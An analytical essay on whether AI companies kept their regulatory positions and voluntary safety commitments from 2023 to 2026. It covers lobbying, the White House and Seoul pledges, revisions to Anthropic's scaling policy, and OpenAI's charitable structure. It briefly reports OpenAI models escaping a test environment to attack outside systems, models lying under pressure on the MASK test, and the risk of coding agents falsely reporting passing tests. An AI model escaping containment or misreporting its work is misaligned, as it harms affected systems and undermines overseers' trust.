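Anthropic's explanations of its draft bill are not very consistent. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, described the draft as a translation of the framework into legal language that left out some of what the company wanted. In December Amodei wrote that it was not even a first draft of a complete bill. He said he had not read it, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, but he accepted responsibility for the mistakes.

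Amodei defended one of the criticised ideas, making the government justify a ban in court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless about what it approves, and that having to defend its decisions forces it to be rigorous. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the draft's high threshold, because Congress could require a court's approval and still let the government act on a serious risk that is not yet imminent.

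Anthropic's 2023 request for testing and auditing is rated *narrowed* because the company still asks for both but has twice sought weaker enforcement than safety advocates wanted. Its 2025 opposition to overriding state laws is rated *kept*. Amodei had objected to blocking state laws without replacing them, but had accepted that a federal standard might take their place. He has since taken a stricter position, writing that any federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which leaves states free to go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). The bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will test that position. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, whose criticism prompted Amodei's December post, had written that Anthropic should now be judged by its actions.

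### Mistral, Meta and exemptions for open models

Mistral's main political campaign concerned the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, while governments were negotiating the final text, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that Europe should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, lobbied for the same approach, and France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on general-purpose models. The final law regulates these models but partly exempts open ones.

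When Mistral launched its closed flagship the following February, some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because supporters of the exemption had presented Mistral as an open European alternative to American technology companies. Mensch's own argument would have spared closed models too, so the launch did not contradict it. In July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for AI models a week later, but a company can comply with a law and still want a lighter one. Its position is *kept*. Expecting Mistral to seek light rules would have predicted its lobbying better than expecting it to defend openness in particular.

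Meta's stated principles matched its interests while its best models were open. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because a developer that publishes weights can't control what others do with them. That August, Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, urged Europe to simplify its rules so that open-source AI could flourish there. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It also began funding political committees that support state candidates who favour lighter AI regulation.

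Meta's interests changed when it made its flagship model closed in April 2026. Open models from other developers now competed with a service it wanted to sell, so it had less reason to seek special treatment for them. But its lobbying doesn't seem to have changed much. Zuckerberg argued for widely available AI again that August.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. At the White House, Zuckerberg said companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The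 administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The accord's audits go further than what Meta had accepted in Europe. But five companies with very different products signed the same document, so it is weak evidence that closing its flagship model changed Meta's views. Meta still prefers rules it can accept voluntarily, though it has dropped its commitment to open flagship models.

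### Support for a slowdown if others join

In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they would accept slower AI development, usually on the condition that others slowed down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked at Davos in January, said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed. In September Lehane called for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop", and Amodei published a plan for slowing down. Leaders of other large AI companies joined Amodei's call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

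*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but need not stop training. Amodei reached this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

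The companies' conditions differ a great deal:

| What the company would do | Condition | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: admit outside evaluators | None | Evaluators get access like employees' and can report what they find |
| Anthropic: limit the pace of progress | Other companies in democracies join, with government support | It delays a model that it could otherwise train or sell |
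| Anthropic: support a slowdown that includes China | Governments agree and can check compliance | It accepts the limits and does not lobby to weaken them |
| OpenAI: slow or stop | A model fails a shared safety standard, or OpenAI judges the risk unacceptable | It holds back a profitable model that fails |
| Google DeepMind: pause | Every other company and country agrees | Google stops when the others do |

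Outsiders can't test whether a company would honour such an offer until its condition is met, and Hassabis's condition is so demanding that it may never be met. Google could make his offer more credible by helping to bring about an agreement, for example by letting inspectors see how much computing power it uses for training.

Evidence that doesn't depend on what rivals do is more useful. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever other companies did, and it has kept that promise, having begun working with some by November. But the evaluators' presence does not in itself slow anything down. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. This was a real sacrifice, though it came just after an embarrassing security failure. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the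 same article thought that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and doubted that xAI ever would voluntarily.

No one can check OpenAI's remaining promise without a published standard. Lehane wrote that safety should take priority if a company can't meet "certain safety bars" without slowing down, but he didn't specify the bars. He also told the Guardian that a national law should include a way to pause development. If Congress considers such a bill, OpenAI's response will be more informative than its statements so far. Federal legislation would also test Amodei, who has listed five things he wants in it, including outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

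### Philosophy or commercial position?

OpenAI's lobbying in 2024 and 2025 is the clearest case in which a company's commercial position predicted its choices better than its stated views did. Altman's testimony implied support for testing before release, but OpenAI had a fast-growing product and strong competitors, and Washington had become hostile to regulation. An outsider who considered only those commercial and political facts would have correctly predicted that OpenAI would resist new legal duties.

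Anthropic's conduct in 2025 is the best evidence for the other side. Like OpenAI, it sold closed models, and it competed for many of the same customers and would have had to obey the same laws. Yet it endorsed SB 53 before the vote and fought the attempt to block state regulation, which hurt its standing with the administration. SB 53 exempts small developers from its main duties, which weakens critics' suspicion that Anthropic wants rules to suppress cheaper open models. And if regulation had been such an obvious advantage for makers of closed models, OpenAI should have supported the bill too.

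Anthropic's philosophy predicted that the company would ask for regulation, but not that its draft bill would set such a high bar for blocking a model. A high bar is roughly what a developer would want if it worried about its own releases being blocked. Supporting regulation is also becoming less of a sacrifice. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Stanton noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), and companies that expect a law have good reason to help write it.

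| Statement and date | What incentives favoured | Later choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: license powerful models and test them before release (May 2023) | Goodwill at first; freedom to release once competition grew | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; called required vetting "disastrous" in 2025 | Reversed |
| OpenAI: federal or European agreements should satisfy state law (August 2025) | Fewer state duties | Asked California for stricter duties, August 2026 | Narrowed |
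| Anthropic: testing and auditing required by law (July 2023) | Mixed: common rules help careful firms but limit releases | Sought weaker enforcement in 2024 and 2026 | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: no blocking of state laws without a federal standard (June 2025) | Giving way, to win political favour | Backed SB 53; its 2026 draft paired an override with federal rules | Kept |
| Anthropic: outside evaluators, whatever rivals do (September 2026) | Secrecy, but also reassuring regulators | Working with evaluators by November 2026 | Kept |
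| Mistral: regulate uses of AI, not models (November 2023) | Light rules | Asked for a delay to the AI Act, July 2025 | Kept |
| Meta: simpler European rules for open AI (August 2024) | Light rules | Refused the EU's code, July 2025 | Kept |
| Google DeepMind: would support a pause if everyone joined (January 2026) | Sounding cautious at no cost | No such agreement exists | Untestable |

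## How voluntary safety commitments have been kept

AI companies have made safety promises that they later had to either keep or break, often when they had a new model to sell. Some were joint promises to governments, and others were rules that a company wrote for itself in its safety framework. Demis Hassabis may never have to act on his offer to pause AI development, because it depends on everyone else pausing too.

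### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, mark AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly on what their models could do.

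Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 narrower indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Vague wording had also been the main difficulty for the political scientists who tried to identify pledges in party manifestos.

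OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 52%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate document, so these scores may understate what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent defences against theft has good reason not to describe them, and would have scored the same as one with none. Meta also scored zero, but it was publishing the weights of its best models at the time, so it had fewer to guard.

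The method can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they had no models that produced either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection charities, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even perfect scores would not show that signing had changed anything, because the researchers had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also advertises them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The researchers recommended that future signatories publish a report after about six months, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

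### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and set thresholds for severe risks. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The commitment contained no exception for competitors' actions.

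Most of the large American developers published frameworks. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI had only a draft by the deadline, made up largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) also signed in Seoul. Two years later, neither had published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

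The index relies more on expert judgement than Wang and colleagues did. Its seven reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026 to give each company letter grades in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and could weigh the evidence within each area as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

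These grades measure the quality of a company's safety practices, not whether it kept its word. Mistral came last partly because it had no framework to assess, and a company that makes no specific promises can get an F without breaking one. The reviewers' comments on the weakened pause pledges of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are more useful here. OpenAI's framework, for example, now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". All four companies had signed the Seoul text, and exceptions for competitors' behavior are hard to reconcile with it.

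### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The framework xAI published in August 2025 had an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as the truth. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

xAI's reply was that the limit didn't apply, because it had designed the model for coding. A programmer may indeed care little about how a coding model answers questions on other subjects. But nothing in the rule as Gallagher reports it confines it to chatbots, and xAI could easily have written in an exception a week earlier, when the coding model must have been nearly finished. Gallagher also argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts as an agent. If a coding agent reports that its software passed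 every test when it didn't, somebody may install the software before anyone checks.

This rule counts as *reversed*. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. The rule may have somewhat influenced that model, although a limit that allows a model to lie 49% of the time is not very demanding.

### OpenAI's disputed safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear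 to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. On this reading, the safeguards would depend on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

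The Midas Project has an interest in finding violations, so its reading of disputed wording calls for some caution. But OpenAI conceded in its own report that the match was doubtful. Because the company put some safeguards in place, the commitment counts as *narrowed*.

After the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked outside systems, there was a similar dispute over whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's top level. In cybersecurity, that level roughly means being able to attack well-defended targets without human help. A successful break-in doesn't prove that a model has reached it, because the target may not have been well defended. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, so the people who decide how to apply the threshold are also responsible for OpenAI's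 sales.

### Google's updated Deep Think

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Extra thinking time accounts for some of that gap, since the first version of Deep Think scored about 45% in November 2025. But the rise from about 45% to 84.6% in three months still looks like a material increase in performance.

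The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations applied. Google later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after updating Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. Gallagher inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

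The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show that Google broke the rule. As quoted, the rule requires Google to evaluate a model but doesn't mention publication, and Google says it did evaluate this one. Google also decides what counts as a material increase. Outsiders therefore can't test whether Google kept the promise, even though its wording seems fairly specific.

### Anthropic's if-then policy

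Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy committed Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold, such as the one for help with biological weapons, and to stop if those safeguards weren't ready. The version in force in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

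Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what much stronger models would need. It hoped other companies would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several small lapses, listed on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The new version of the policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic's explanation that the short interval had led to rushed tests is reasonable, but the change relaxed a deadline the company had missed. In March 2025 it also dropped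 a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

A bigger test came in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the bioweapons threshold, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers and block dangerous biological content. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security standard slightly easier to meet by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to withstand. Still, the company did what its policy required without waiting for proof that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described the cost as reasonable, so this was a real but not especially demanding test of the commitment.

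The safeguards had a large gap, however. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations between Claude and the contractors who helped train it. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking to cause harm could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

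When Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations, it found 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, so the gap may have done no harm. But the policy required strict filtering or, for trusted users, access controls and monitoring, and these contractors had neither the filtering nor the monitoring. Anthropic's promise to apply stricter safeguards at the threshold therefore counts as *narrowed*.

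### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, while the contractor gap was still open, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and gave three reasons.

One problem was that Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and its results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it thought this evidence was too uncertain to persuade them.

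Anthropic also cited slow government action and a shift in political priorities towards competitiveness and growth. Its last reason was that one company might be unable to meet the policy's highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

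All three reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Older versions required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves at higher safety levels, but the new policy only recommends this to the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, concluded that the company had dropped its commitment to pause.

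Anthropic's policy still includes two conditional promises to delay a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together in capability and at least one lacks strong safety measures.

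Anthropic added two kinds of publication, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report. The roadmap lists goals that the company will report on but does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic has met some of them, including a goal to find weaknesses in its biological classifiers at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them, which it completed in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The Risk Report is due every three to six months and covers the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. In some circumstances an outside expert must review the report and publish an assessment.

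Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2012 for building only tools, now works at Anthropic and led the revision. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he conceded that readers could easily have thought the company couldn't change the old policy, but said Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Gallagher quotes him as explaining that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

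He is right that the old promise had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that a footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Readers of the footnotes would have been less surprised by version 3.0, much as close readers of OpenAI's charter would have been less surprised when OpenAI stopped publishing its methods. But Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was firm.

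In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard voluntary safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who fund training would not tolerate rules that hurt returns. They were right about the commitment to pause but wrong about the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic introduced and has kept.

Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards counts as *reversed*, although the company announced the change and gave its reasons. The remaining promises to delay depend mostly on what other companies do.

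### The threshold for automated research

The change soon mattered because Anthropic's models were getting much better at AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of one of its junior researchers, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

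Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the junior-researcher threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. Each revision is defensible, but together they made it hard for anyone outside the company to tell when the threshold would be reached.

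In early November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might soon reach the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice large accelerations in its research in time (IT之家, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). On 9 November, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not reached the threshold. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

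This announcement is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument, because a company under less pressure to deny its models' abilities acknowledged a danger before it had fully arrived. But doing so also carried much lighter obligations than it once would have. Reaching the threshold now commits Anthropic to security research, detailed logging of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, whereas the older policy would probably have required defences against state-backed thieves or a pause. IT之家 also noted that sceptics might see the warning as promotion, since it appeared in a document written to sell shares.

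Anthropic has also revised its new promises, both strengthening and weakening them. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth. But version 3.0 had relied on many employees seeing the full text and objecting if the public version left out too much. The original promise to staff lasted less than five months and counts as *narrowed*.

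### Restraint that no rule required

Anthropic has also held back models when its policy did not clearly oblige it to. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of these flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, with some runs costing less than $50. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their software first.

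The published policy probably did not require this. Earlier versions listed cyberattacks only as an ability the company was assessing, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 removed even those references, so the policy had no cybersecurity threshold for the model to cross. Mythos Preview may have been capable enough to fall under the policy's section on sabotage by AI systems, but in that section Anthropic had promised to report on the risk and its monitoring, not to limit sales.

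Someone relying on the policy, or only on the revenue from general sales, would therefore have failed to predict one of the most cautious releases of 2026. Anthropic did have other reasons for caution, since a wave of attacks using its model would have been disastrous for its reputation and its relations with Washington. That June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, within days of its release. Anthropic held back Mythos over worries about misuse without having promised to, as OpenAI had done with its staged release of GPT-2. Anthropic's decision is probably better evidence of conviction, because the company had a large business through which it could have sold the model.

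On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's two promises to delay don't seem to have required the pause, since Anthropic had close competitors and no evidence that all of them were being careful. However, the policy had stated since April that the company could pause whenever it thought best.

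Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had therefore paused general release. This is much weaker than the old commitment, which also covered training. Anthropic can keep improving its models and using them internally, and it can end the pause when it likes. The decision was also less than a week old in early December. If competitors release stronger models that winter and Anthropic still waits, the pause will become one of the most expensive acts of restraint by any AI company.

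### Ignoring, reinterpreting and rewriting a rule

Gallagher divides these failures into cases where companies ignored their rules, evaded them or changed them. Some of these are easier for outsiders to notice than others.

An outsider can catch a company ignoring a rule if the rule contains a number and the company publishes the result. Anyone could compare xAI's limit of 50% with its score of 71.9%, but only because xAI published both figures. Companies that state precise limits and report their results are therefore easier to catch than more secretive ones.

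*Reinterpreting* a rule is harder to detect because the wording stays the same. The company's reading of it may appear only deep in a technical report, as OpenAI's did. In Google's case, outsiders became suspicious because a new model appeared a week later. If Google had waited three months, they might never have connected the two releases. Even when outsiders notice, they can argue about the wording indefinitely unless somebody has the authority to decide.

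Of the ways a company can depart from a commitment, *rewriting* the rule is the easiest to see, if the company publishes the new text and keeps the old one available. Anthropic does both, and it marks the changes in most revisions. But after the rewrite, the company complies with its policy, so an auditor who checks its conduct against the current version will find nothing wrong. Outsiders also learn of the change too late to plan for it.

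The contractor gap fits none of these categories, because Anthropic broke its own rule and did not notice for eleven months. No outsider could have found the gap, and the public learned of it from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. The policy revision that removed the promise to pause had also introduced these reports, so in this respect outsiders got more information under the weaker policy than under the stronger one.

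| Statement and date | What incentives favoured | Later choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Z.ai: safety framework by February 2025 (May 2024) | Avoiding limits on later releases | No published framework by June 2026 | Reversed |
| xAI: safety framework by February 2025 (May 2024) | Avoiding limits on later releases | Draft on time; fuller version six months late | Narrowed |
| xAI: no model that lies more than half the time on MASK (August 2025) | Releasing a new coding model | Grok Code Fast 1, at 71.9%, a week later | Reversed |
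| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity (April 2025) | Releasing without further delay | GPT-5.3-Codex, with safeguards that may fall short, February 2026 | Narrowed |
| Google: new evaluations after a material increase in performance (in force February 2026) | Releasing without further delay | Updated Deep Think; says it ran tests but published none at launch | Untestable |
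| Anthropic: stricter safeguards at the bioweapons threshold (September 2023) | Delay, though the cost was moderate | ASL-3 from May 2025, but filters off for contractors until April 2026 | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: no training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards (September 2023) | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Dropped the commitment, February 2026 | Reversed |
| Anthropic: a Risk Report every three to six months (February 2026) | Keeping lapses private | August 2026 report disclosed the contractor gap | Kept |
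| Anthropic: complete Risk Reports for all staff with ordinary clearance (February 2026) | Secrecy as the company grew | At least 200 employees from July 2026 | Narrowed |

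## How law can bind a company to its own statements

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, nobody outside the company could sue to enforce it. A company's statement becomes enforceable only if a law attaches a duty to it and gives somebody the right to sue. American charity law, consumer law, company law and three new state laws on AI all do this to some extent. They differ mainly in who may sue and in how easily the company can change the statement first.

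### OpenAI's mission and charity law

A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so this duty applies to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business today. State attorneys general can enforce the duty in court, and the IRS can withdraw the tax exemption of a charity that abandons its purpose.

A non-profit must describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. For 2016, OpenAI said it aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

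OpenAI deleted the promise to share from its 2018 tax return. In 2021 it stopped offering to help the world build safe AI and said it would develop and deploy the technology itself. In 2022 it added "safely" to its mission of building AI that "benefits humanity". In the tax return for 2024, which came out in November 2025, it shortened the mission statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", removing the references to safety and financial return.

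Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every earlier return included the word "safely". In the article's list of wordings, the word appears only in those for 2022 and 2023, though the others mention "safe AI technology". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, said it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if neither board's mission mentions it.

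The loss of "safely" probably matters less than it seems, because the new sentence closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter and the tax return only summarises a purpose that the non-profit's certificate of incorporation sets out. The phrase about financial return was more specific, but OpenAI kept it in its tax returns until 2023, four years after setting up a profit-making arm for investors, so the wording evidently did little to restrain the company.

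In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its non-profit foundation kept a 26% stake, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. OpenAI had originally planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but it changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

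The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The non-profit alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and this non-profit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

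OpenAI also signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). OpenAI must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The agreement sets no fine, so the main threat is a court order. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that Page Hedley, a former employee who had helped organise a campaign against the restructuring, saw the mission-only rule and the power to halt releases as "silver linings".

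The conditions still leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Directors must put the mission first, but the mission no longer mentions safety, and a director could argue that a fast release benefits humanity more than a slow one. The non-profit's board can give up the special shares that guarantee its control. The agreement also requires only two of the non-profit's directors to stay off the corporation's board, so most of the people supervising the corporation may also sit on its board.

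Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It arguably tried in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Microsoft and the employees objected, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The attorneys general can now go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions, which nobody could do on the board's behalf in 2023. But they can't make the safety committee stop a profitable release if its members don't want to.

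### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its founding purpose. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the organisation into a business. According to Fortune, Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to charity. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, that Musk had known this, and that he sued because he could not have control.

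The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise or broken one. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence.

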